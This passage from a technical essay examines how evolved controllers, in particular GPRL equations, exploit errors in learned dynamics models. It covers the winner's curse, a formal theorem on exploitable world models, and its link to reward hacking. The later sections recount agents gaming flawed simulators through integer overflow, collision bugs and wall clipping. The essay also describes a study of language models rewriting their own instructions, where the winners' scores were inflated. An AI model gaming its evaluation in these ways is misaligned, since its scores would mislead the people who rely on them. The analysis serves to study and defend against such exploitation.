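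On the mountain car, the copies did almost as well as GPRL's equations. On the cart and pole, they did worse at almost every level of complexity, and their results varied much more from run to run. On the Industrial Benchmark, they failed completely.

The problem is that the copying search scores an equation by its average error in the action over the recorded states, and ignores what the action leads to. An equation that pushes too weakly in the few states where the pole is about to fall can have a small average error and still drop the pole. Once it drifts away from the original's path, it also reaches states for which it has no examples. *Evolutionary Methods*, a set of research slides, makes the same point about imitation in general, and cites work by Landajuela and colleagues in favour of generating new policies with an expert's help.

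A neural policy can still be a good source of ideas. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers studied how a trained network adjusted the settings of an evolutionary algorithm, wrote a formula by hand based on what they saw, then tuned it automatically. Both versions beat all existing baselines.

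The failed copies had the same restricted form as GPRL's equations, so being short is not enough to make an equation a good controller, and shortness alone cannot explain the reversal.

### Did the neural policy exploit its model?

Model exploitation would explain the reversal, which occurred on two tasks, but the 2017 comparison does not rule out other causes.

Hein and colleagues compared ten GPRL runs with a single neural policy per task. In the other 2017 study of the Industrial Benchmark, ten neural policies trained on one model had similar training errors, yet their average true rewards ranged from −162.9 to −172.6 per step. That study attributes the spread to sensitivity to the model's prediction errors, which supports the idea that policies exploit those errors. But the spread also means that a single network may perform worse than is typical by chance.

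They also did not try a smaller network, a penalty on large weights or a shorter training run. The two kinds of policy differed in size, form and search method, and any of these differences could have affected the result.

The final test changed the start states as well as the dynamics. On the Industrial Benchmark, each score during the search came from only 100 start states, and a policy with thousands of weights could have fitted those states instead of the model's errors. Running the finished policies on the model from the new start states would have separated the two effects.

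In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation*, Hein (2019) supplied one missing comparison by training ten neural policies per task. He found their weights by *particle swarm optimisation*, in which a swarm of candidate solutions moves towards the best ones found so far. He also added a *swing-up* task, where the cart must first bring the pole upright. The table gives mean penalties over ten runs. The rise in penalty from the model to the true system is the average fitness gap, though different start states may also affect it.

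| Task | Neural: model | Neural: true | Rise | Equation: model | Equation: true | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.59 | 43.31 | 1.72 | 41.06 | 42.97 | 1.91 |
| Cart and pole | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Swing-up | 36.2 | 40.1 | 3.9 | 39 | 49 | 10 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 5,768 | 6,280 | 512 | 5,660 | 6,150 | 490 |

Only the cart and pole shows the reversal of 2017, with the network slightly ahead on the model and slightly behind on the true system. On the Industrial Benchmark, the equations led by 108 points on the model and a similar 130 on the true system, so exploitation isn't needed to explain their lead. The equations lost a little more than the networks on the mountain car and far more on the swing-up, although their swing-up results varied so widely (the standard error of the 49 is 7) that the average is only a rough guide. Particle swarm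 optimisation may exploit a model less than other ways of training a network, so the thesis doesn't refute the explanation for the networks of 2017. It does show that neural policies don't generally lose more than equations.

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) compare the cart-pole results in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* with those of two classical controllers. The *linear quadratic regulator* is the best linear controller for a system assumed to be linear. The *PID controller*, which they tuned by hand, reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They also tested *fuzzy rules*, which are if-then rules with gradual boundaries, and a *planner*, which searches the model for the best sequence of actions, applies the first one and then searches again.

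| Controller | Penalty on the model | Penalty on the true system | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
| PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Fuzzy rules with three of the four inputs | 2.31 | 3.30 | 0.99 |
| Two fuzzy rules with all four inputs | 2.02 | 2.72 | 0.70 |
| Four to six fuzzy rules | 1.82 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| One short linear equation from GPRL | 2.00 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
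| Best GPRL equations of any length | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Planner | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |

The linear quadratic regulator's penalty rose by 0.78 on the true system, even though no evolutionary search had selected it for its score on the network model. The PID controller lost as much as the neural policy. Any controller would therefore probably suffer most of the neural policy's loss on this task, so exploitation of the network model probably explains little of it.

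The planner is a much clearer case. It could choose any action at each step, and it had by far the best score on the model but the worst on the true system of any controller in the table. Yet the same kind of planner did best on the Industrial Benchmark, where Hein and colleagues measured an average true reward of −159.8 per step, against −167.0 for the neural policies. It also gave nearly the same result in all ten trials. The freedom to choose any action hurt true performance on one task and helped it on the other, even though both planners replanned from a real reading at each step.

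### Limiting complexity as a guard

Limiting an equation's complexity should give some protection against model error. The search has fewer policies to choose from, so fewer will happen to benefit from the model's errors. A short equation also applies one rule everywhere, which makes it harder for the policy to behave differently in the small region where the model is wrong.

The cart-pole figures modestly support this idea. Going from two fuzzy rules to four or six improved the penalty by 0.20 on the model but by only 0.03 on the true system. Going from the short linear equation to the best equations of any length improved it by 0.12 on the model and 0.02 on the true system. Most of the gain from extra complexity did not carry over to the true system, though the longer policies did no worse than the short ones.

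A limit that is too tight can reduce performance more on the true system than on the model. The fuzzy policy that used only three of the four inputs was 0.29 worse than the two rules with all four on the model, but 0.58 worse on the true system. In the swing-up task, the equations also trailed the networks by a larger average margin on the true system than on the model.

Keeping policies simple does not protect against a large model error that a simple policy can exploit. For example, the policy of never pushing, which would do well on the pole model without an action term, is the equation $a=0$, with a complexity of 1.

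The complexity count also ignores the size of the constants. In the follow-up by Hein and colleagues, the linear quadratic regulator multiplies the pole's angle by 38.8, while GPRL's linear equation multiplies it by 6.98. The two terms have the same complexity, but an error in the predicted angle changes the first more than five times as much. To make policies insensitive to small errors, a designer has to limit the constants too, or penalise abrupt actions in the reward.

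A complexity limit may be most useful for choosing from the finished list of equations. Past some length, each addition to the equation improves the model score only slightly, and on the cart and pole such gains largely failed to carry over from the model to the system. Choosing the equation where the gains level off sacrifices little model score and makes the policy easier to check by eye. It doesn't make the model more accurate, and an equation can be short because the data lacked evidence that it needed another variable.

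### From benchmarks towards real machines

In 2020, Hein and colleagues also tried GPRL on a physical cart and pole built from cheap parts. A person drove the cart with a game pad, which produced about 17,000 transitions. The sensors were noisy and gave no direct reading of the velocities, so the policy could draw on the last ten steps, or 50 numbers in all. The search found

$$a_t=\dot\rho_{t-1}+\rho_{t-7}+25\,\theta_t-\frac{\theta_{t-9}}{\dot\theta_{t-8}+0.65}$$

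and this equation balanced the pole at the first attempt. It is a real success on hardware, but a single one, without measured penalties or a neural policy for comparison. The equation also shows what readability is good for. If the angular velocity eight steps earlier was close to −0.65, the denominator is nearly zero and the command can become enormous. An engineer can spot this on paper and rule it out, which would be much harder with the weights of a network.

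*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) applies GPRL to a chemical reactor that turns a small molecule, the monomer, into a polymer. The reaction releases heat, and too high a temperature can spoil the product. A PID controller heats and cools the tank to hold a temperature setpoint. Hein and Labisch kept this controller and evolved an equation that continually adjusts its setpoint.

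The plant's usual recipes keep the setpoint constant, so recordings of them don't show the effect of changing it. Hein and Labisch therefore produced 100 new runs, changing the setpoint once in each, at a random time, to a value between 352 and 365 kelvin. They trained a recurrent network on these runs and evaluated it during training by its average error over the next ten predictions instead of one.

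The search ran for 100 generations with 500 equations in each. Every score came from 100 start states and rollouts of ten steps of ten seconds. A batch in the reactor takes 10 to 40 minutes, so the model had to be right for only a small part of one at a time. The reward was the negative square of the difference between the intended temperature $S$ and the actual temperature $T$. The scores barely improved beyond a complexity of 10, and after talking to process experts, Hein and Labisch chose an equation of complexity 9. Converted to kelvin, with times in seconds, it gives the PID controller the setpoint

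$$\hat T_t=S+(S-T_t)-(T_t-T_{t-30})-6.5$$

The equation starts from the intended temperature, adds the amount by which the reactor is too cold, and subtracts its temperature rise over the last 30 seconds and a constant 6.5 kelvin. The constant presumably makes up for the heat of the reaction. The control software then keeps the result between 352 and 365 kelvin, which limits the harm a bad command can do.

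The new policy reduced the deviation from the intended temperature by 33.5 percent at 358 kelvin, 37.7 percent at 362 and 30.1 percent at 365. At 352 kelvin the reduction was only 0.3 percent, because the policy couldn't lower the setpoint any further. Both the training data and these tests came from a simulation that Siemens supplies as a template for its control software. The results therefore show that an equation evolved on a learned model also worked on a hand-built one, but not how it would perform on a real reactor. Hein and Labisch repeat the claim that simple controllers resist model errors better than black boxes, but they didn't train a neural policy to test it.

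According to TH Köln's talk announcement *Interpretable Control for Industrial Systems by Genetic Programming*, engineers have also evaluated GPRL on traffic lights and wind turbines, and its policies very often performed about as well as policies that people can't interpret. The announcement gives no figures.

More recent work has developed parts of the 2017 procedure separately. *BASIL* (2025) evolves compact symbolic rules and keeps an archive of varied solutions, but it evolves them online instead of on a model learned beforehand. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model proposes the controller's program and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants, which GPRL adjusted through small random changes. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Industrial Benchmark,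 to test a combination of a PID controller and a neural policy. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure closely, but with a neural policy in place of an equation. It fits a dynamics model to recorded data, freezes the model, and optimises the policy without contact with the robot.

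## How model error changes which policy wins

In Hein's thesis, the neural policies for the cart and pole scored slightly better than the equations on the network model and slightly worse on the true system. The fitness gap $\Delta$, which is model fitness minus true fitness, shows when such a reversal occurs. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$F(\pi)-F(\pi')=\big[\tilde F(\pi)-\tilde F(\pi')\big]-\big[\Delta(\pi)-\Delta(\pi')\big]$$

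The policy that scores better on the model is therefore worse on the real system if its gap is larger than the other policy's by more than its lead. The neural policies led by 0.05 points on the model, but their gap was 0.17 points larger, so they were 0.12 points behind on the real system. A small difference in gap can reverse a small lead, and leads tend to be small late in a search, when many of the trees are closely related.

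### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose that $N$ policies are equally good, and that each score contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The errors average out over the group, but the winner is simply the policy with the largest error in its favour. Its score is too high by these amounts on average:

| Number of policies | Average error in the winner's score |
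|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85$s$ |
| 10 | 1.5$s$ |
| 100 | 2.5$s$ |
| 1,000 | 3.2$s$ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9$s$ |

According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, there is no exact formula for the general case. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for any $N$ from 2 to 100 million: $(0.2069\ln(\ln N)+0.942)^4$ standard deviations. The error grows slowly with the size of the search, rising by only half from a thousand policies to a million, whereas doubling $s$ doubles it.

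Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of how organisations choose between alternatives. The value for three options comes from one of their examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*. The same value applies to a single tournament in the cart-pole search, where the best of three random trees becomes a parent.

In a real population some policies are better than others. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of their true fitness, and suppose that true fitness is also normally distributed and unrelated to the errors. If $\kappa_N$ is the multiplier in the table (3.2 for a thousand policies), the winner's score exceeds the population average by $\kappa_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, which splits into

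$$\text{real lead}=\kappa_N\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}},\qquad \text{error}=\kappa_N\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

With a thousand policies and $s=1$, this gives:

| Spread of true fitness, $\sigma$ | Winner's lead in score | Real part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

A search often starts near the top of this table and moves down, because selection removes the bad policies and leaves policies that are more alike. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow.

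*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same split and tests it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model writes four new versions, and the one that scores best on a set of test questions wins. With 16 questions, only 1 to 51 percent of the winner's lead over the others was real, depending on the model and task. The predicted share differed from the observed one by about 6 percentage points on average. The prediction assumes a normal distribution, and it overestimated the real share where a few very bad versions violated that assumption. The same error is possible with evolved policies, because a population of random equations is likely to contain many very bad ones.

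Choosing the policy with the highest score is still sensible under these assumptions, because that policy is better than average whenever $\sigma$ is above zero. But it is rarely the best policy in the population. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that if two normally distributed quantities are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks highest on both quantities approaches $1/N$ as the number of items $N$ grows.

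The effect also appears in evolutionary searches. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes a search that evolved arrangements of small language models for writing code and scored each candidate in a single run. When the researchers averaged five runs instead, scores dropped by 5 to 7 percent. The best arrangement after rechecking did not come from the search with the highest scores. The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate, which helps because much of the error in the scores was random.

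### Random error and inherited error

Testing each policy from more start states reduces the random error but not the fitness gap, which differs between policies. Selection favors policies with large gaps just as it favors those with lucky draws, so $s$ in the tables above can also stand for the spread of fitness gaps across the population.

If a policy scored well because it drew easy start states, its copies lose that advantage when they face new ones in the next generation. But if it scored well because of a model error, such as too much friction at the pole's hinge, its copies keep the whole advantage, and children with similar equations may keep most of it.

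Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the *breeder's equation*, $R=h^2S$. The improvement in the next generation ($R$) is the parents' lead over their generation's average ($S$) multiplied by the heritable share of the variation ($h^2$). For a population of policies, suppose that true fitness has a variance of 4, the fitness gap a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 1, all independent. Tournaments of three then select parents that score $0.85\times\sqrt6\approx2.1$ points above the average. About 1.4 points of this lead come from true fitness, 0.35 from the fitness gap and 0.35 from luck. If children fully inherit the first two, ten generations at this rate raise the average true fitness by 14 points and the average gap by 3.5. Luck still contributes 0.35 points to each new set of parents' lead, but it doesn't accumulate because it is redrawn each generation.

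These numbers are invented, and crossover often breaks up whatever made a parent score well. But the example shows why evolution can exploit a systematic error more and more over successive generations, which it can't do with noise that changes at every evaluation. The error can also influence selection more as the search goes on. Once most policies control the real system about as well as possible, their true fitness varies little, so differences in the gap decide more of the tournaments.

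When every generation is tested from the same start states, a child also inherits its parent's luck, because similar policies tend to do well from the same starts. Hu and Tang measured this effect by reusing one set of test questions for up to 20 rounds. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on others when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Using new questions in every round kept error from earlier rounds out of the next comparison, but it did not improve the final instructions in the one setting where they tried it.

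*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods can do much better when they don't score surviving parents again, even if a fixed fraction of evaluations is faulty. When a solution survives on a score that is too high, the search can usually find a nearby solution that truly deserves that score. If a good parent is scored again, it may score badly by chance and lose its place to a worse child. This argument depends on faults being random and on a nearby solution being as good as the false score, but a flaw in the model can produce scores that no policy could reach on the real system.

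Holding back some of the data doesn't remove systematic error either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to maximise employment, and designed it so that no assignment rule could beat random assignment. The usual procedure is to fit a model to past outcomes, choose the assignments that look best and estimate the benefit with a model. In the simulation, this procedure produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Published studies that evaluated such rules with models had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. Those rules may still be useful, since one of the teams has since established real gains with a method that doesn't use a model.

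Bastani and colleagues also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on test data, the past assignments were random, and the policy is chosen on one half of the data and evaluated on the other. Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, but two models of the same form can share a bias. For example, a second pole model without an action term, fitted to the other half of the same operator's logs, would also predict that the pole rights itself, and would give the same excellent score to the policy that never pushes.

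### A small model error that reverses a ranking

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show a reversal without any luck or any obvious fault in the model:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,x_t$$

The controller should keep $x$ near zero, and the policy is a single constant $k$, the strength of the correction. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^2+100u_t^2$, so large corrections are penalized heavily. Without correction, the state drifts away from zero in the real system, where $a=1.05$, but returns to zero in the model, where $a=0.95$. Starting from $x=1$ with no correction, the model predicts 0.95 for the next step, while the real value is 1.05.

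The policy multiplies the state by $a-k$ at every step. Starting at 1, the total cost over 50 steps is

$$C(k)=(1+100k^2)\sum_{t=0}^{49}(a-k)^{2t}$$

| Strength of correction, $k$ | Cost on the model | Cost on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 1,273 |
| 0.058 (cheapest on the model) | 6.5 | 46 |
| 0.153 (cheapest on the real system) | 9.2 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 18 |

Doing nothing has a slightly lower cost on the model than correcting with $k=0.2$, but about 70 times the cost on the real system. A search over all values of $k$ would instead choose $k=0.058$, which has an even lower cost on the model. On the real system, that policy has a cost of 46, when 17 was possible.

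Between $k=0.058$ and $k=0.153$, every increase in $k$ raises the cost on the model and lowers it on the real system. The model therefore ranks any two policies in this range in the wrong order, and small mutations that improve the model score move $k$ away from the best value for the real system.

The size of the model error is a poor guide to whether it changes which policy wins. With $a=0.96$, the model would be almost as far from the truth, but it would still correctly rank $k=0.2$ (11.8) ahead of $k=0$ (12.5). The order reverses only when $a$ falls below about 0.957.

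### Error that compounds over the horizon

The model makes the same error under both policies, predicting the next state too low by a tenth of the current one. What happens to the error afterwards depends on the policy:

| Steps | $k=0$: model | $k=0$: real | $k=0.2$: model | $k=0.2$: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 11.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

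Under $k=0.2$, the model and the real system never differ by more than 0.21, because the corrections shrink the difference along with the state. Under $k=0$, nothing shrinks the difference, which exceeds 11 by the end. The fitness gap is 1,263 for $k=0$ and less than 7 for $k=0.2$.

Shortening the rollouts to ten steps would make the model and the real system agree on the better policy, but that policy is the wrong one for a system that has to run for fifty steps. On the model, doing nothing ($k=0$) scores better than $k=0.2$ at every rollout length. On the real system, it scores slightly better over ten steps (16.1 against 17.3, where lower is better), but $k=0.2$ scores better from eleven steps onwards. Ten-step rollouts would therefore favour $k=0$ even on a perfect model.

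Rewards with sharp thresholds can turn a small error in the state into a large error in the score. In the cart-pole task of Hein and colleagues, the reward is −1 at every step after the pole falls. Suppose a policy lets the real pole fall after 60 of the 100 steps, but on the model catches it just in time and keeps it close to upright. With a discount factor of 0.97, the last 40 steps alone make the model's score about 3.8 points too high. A policy that let the pole lean for the whole run without falling would lose less than that.

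### A formal definition of model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, defines exploitation by reversed rankings like the one above. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ if $T$ describes the system's transitions. For a given task and set of policies, $T$ and another transition model $T'$ are *exploitable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

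$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

In the linear example, $T$ is the real system, $T'$ is the model, and the two policies are $k=0.2$ and $k=0$. The definition considers only the order of the policies' scores, so a model whose scores are all badly wrong passes if it ranks every pair correctly. The definition also doesn't involve a search. A reversed pair makes exploitation possible, but an evolutionary run may never find it.

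The paper's main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy is a table that gives the probability of each action in each state. A set of policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy and every policy that slight changes to its probabilities could produce. On such a set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

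The proof uses the effect of small changes to a policy on its value under each model. If the directions of steepest improvement differ at some policy, then some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions instead agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities, and for such functions agreement on a small region extends everywhere. The two models then rank every pair the same way.

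The theorem still holds when the search is restricted to good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best one. It also holds for policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. But it doesn't show how large the reversals are, and the researchers acknowledge that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter in practice.

### The safe horizon

To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A pair counts as $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if each model puts its preferred policy ahead by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of next states. No pair of policies is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount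 factor, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1, the reward of one perfect step, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt\delta$. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for an error of 0.01, about 33 for 0.001, and 101 for 0.0001. Planning ten times as far therefore takes a model about a hundred times as accurate. The paper also gives a simpler, more cautious rule, which is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, or 10 steps for an error of 0.01.

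The formula comes from a bound on how much the value of one policy can differ between the models. With $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, the difference is at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

If a different policy led by more than $\varepsilon$ under each model, the two differences would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B\le\varepsilon$, so solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

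Some systems reach this limit exactly. For example, a system might have a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a dead end that gives none. Action A always stays in the good state, while action B has a 1 percent chance of leading to the dead end. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, always choosing A is worth 11 in reality but 10 on the model, and always choosing B is worth 10 in reality but 11 on the model. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and its value for each is off by exactly 1. At a longer horizon, the error would exceed the tolerance. Most models have less harmful errors, so many stay within the tolerance well beyond their safe horizon.

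For control problems the formula is often too strict to use. A discount factor of 0.97, as in the cart-pole task, corresponds to an effective horizon of 33 steps and would require $\delta$ below about 0.001. But $\delta$ compares the probabilities of states, not the distances between them. If the real pole is certain to reach 5.0 degrees and the model predicts 5.1 with certainty, the two have no next state in common, and $\delta$ is 1. The guarantee then covers only two steps, however good the model is by ordinary standards. Dividing the states into coarse cells would help, but it would add an approximation.

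### How it relates to reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is defined the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two transition models. One policy is better under the intended reward, and the other is better under the reward in use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes this definition from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues and shows that the connection holds in only one direction.

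A wrong reward can also cause any reversal that a wrong model causes. If the model ranks the worse of two policies higher, a reward that favours the states and actions this policy visits more often can produce the same ranking under the true dynamics. The designer therefore can't tell from a bad score alone whether the reward or the model is wrong.

An error in the reward function can reverse the ranking of two policies even when no error in the dynamics could. Suppose the intended reward function rewards action A in every state, but the one in use rewards action B instead. A policy that always chooses A is better under the intended function, and a policy that always chooses B is better under the one in use. No error in the dynamics could reverse their ranking under the intended function, because the return doesn't depend on which states the system visits.

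Reward functions and transition models also differ when the set of policies is finite. For reward functions, mild conditions guarantee that some imperfect but safe substitute exists, one whose ranking differs from that of the intended reward without reversing any pair. It can do this by giving equal scores to policies that really differ. The same conditions don't guarantee such a substitute for transition models. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the full reward in both of the system's states, one earns it in a single state, and one never earns it. These three policies have the same order under any dynamics, so every model, however wrong, ranks them correctly. The missing guarantee therefore doesn't mean that exploitation is inevitable in finite sets.

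### What the theorem leaves open for genetic programming

The policies in a genetic programming run don't fill an open set. With a cap on complexity and constants of limited precision, there are finitely many equations. Even if the constants are treated as continuous, each form of equation has only a few adjustable numbers. The policy $u=-kx$ has one, while a table with a separate entry for every state could have thousands. An evolved equation also normally picks one action in each state with certainty, whereas the theorem concerns sets that include policies with some randomness. The cart and pole are outside the theorem's scope even for neural policies, because positions and angles vary continuously.

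The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an imperfect model must misrank some pair of evolved equations. The model can still do so, even when there are few policies to compare. In the linear example there are only two, and the model ranks them in the wrong order.

A wrong model can rank a small family of policies correctly or incorrectly. The paper illustrates this with a three-state system in which each policy has a single probability $\theta$ of choosing the first of two actions, whatever the state. One wrong model, which mixes the true transitions with uniform randomness, ranks all these policies correctly, while another completely reverses their order.

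A complexity limit only removes policies, so it can remove reversed pairs but never add any. Whether the remaining policies are safe depends on the equations, task and model error. Even for finite systems, the researchers know of no simple conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a safe imperfect model to exist, and they suspect there may be none.

### Model errors that do no harm

A badly wrong model can still lead to a good controller if it ranks the policies well enough. Halving every score, or distorting the scores in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change which policy wins a tournament.

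The model error in the linear example does little harm if corrections are penalised less. With a cost of $x^2+u^2$ in place of $x^2+100u^2$, the best policy on the wrong model is $k=0.58$, which has a cost of 1.72 on the real system, compared with 1.69 for the best possible policy. The model is as wrong as before, but the optimum is no longer near the edge of stability. The real system settles for any $k$ between 0.05 and 2.05, and the model for any $k$ between −0.05 and 1.95, so the two ranges differ only at their ends. The heavier penalty pushed the search towards the lower end, where policies that stabilise the model barely work on the real system or fail completely.

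Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, make a more extreme argument with the cart and pole. Near upright, with a heavy cart and a slow-moving pole, the motion is approximately

$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g}{L}\,\theta+\frac{u}{ML},\qquad u=u_1\theta+u_2\dot\theta$$

where $g$ is gravity, $L$ the length of the pole and $M$ the mass of the cart. They fill in the coefficients of a model at random, find values of $u_1$ and $u_2$ that stabilise this made-up system, and apply them to the real one. For a wide variety of random models, this balances the real pole, although the model predicts nothing useful and has the masses and lengths wrong.

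It works because a wide range of values is good enough for balancing. Freeman and colleagues write that almost any pair of negative values will do, although by their own equation $u_1$ must also be large enough to outweigh gravity. Their appendix formally claims only that the chance of success is above zero, and they caution that most problems allow much less freedom.

For their harder test, the swing-up task, Freeman and colleagues trained a policy that saw the true state only occasionally, together with a network that filled in the missing observations. They rewarded the pair only for performance on the task, not for accurate predictions. Then they trained new policies entirely inside the resulting model and moved them to the original simulation. With about 3 to 5 percent of true observations, some of the models were good enough for a policy to learn the swing-up in them. These models did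 better than a conventional prediction model of the same size, but no better than one ten times as wide. In one of the learned models, the pole came to rest at a slant instead of upright. The policy trained there could swing up the pole in the original simulation and balance it for a while, but then the pole fell.

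## How evolved policies exploit a model, and how to recognise it

A policy that the model ranks too high does harm only once the search finds it. Evolutionary searches have found many such policies. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, several involving simulator errors. They chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how exploits work but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

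### Flaws in hand-built simulators

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small networks that moved their joints. His first simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when a part moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

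A limb that swings like a weight on a spring shows where the extra speed can come from. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its frequency in radians per second and $h$ the time step. The simplest form of the Euler method gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+h\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-h\,\omega^2x_t$$

The limb's energy is proportional to $E=v^2+\omega^2x^2$, which stays constant on a real spring without friction. In the simulation,

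$$E_{t+1}=(1+h^2\omega^2)\,E_t$$

With a time step of a millisecond, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second, while one that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it had at the start. These are not Sims's settings. Rapid twitching therefore gives a creature energy that its muscles did not supply.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different error, in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

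Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution could therefore make the simulation less accurate by making the robot smaller, and selection favoured robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and a corrective force then pushed them back up. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, a cell that sinks to a depth $d$ without resistance gains up to $\tfrac12kd^2$ of spurious energy. Doubling the time step can let a cell moving at a given speed sink twice as deep, which quadruples that energy. The team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose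 its time step.

The "exploding" robots that Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe also get their speed from a failed correction. A physics engine calculates the forces that hold two parts together at a joint. If the controller drives the joint too hard, the engine may not find the right forces in time, and the parts separate. Later corrections can then throw the main body forward.

Errors in computer arithmetic can have the same result. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Solutions scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces too large for the program to store,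 so the stored values sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force and gave a perfect score to braking that would have wrecked the aircraft.

A formula can also be accurate over the range its designers intended and fail outside it. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The error was in the energy model rather than the goal of low energy, although Lehman and colleagues list this case under badly specified fitness functions.

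Simulators also lack rules that nobody thought to write down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground, so the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. The players learned by reinforcement learning, so these exploits are not limited to evolution.

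### The VizDoom experiment

A learned model is most likely to be wrong where it has no training data. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, evolved controllers inside such a model and then tested them in the original game, VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. In their task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average reward over 100 runs is above 750.

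The experiment had five steps:

1. Record 10,000 runs of the game with random actions.
2. Train a network to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers, $z$.
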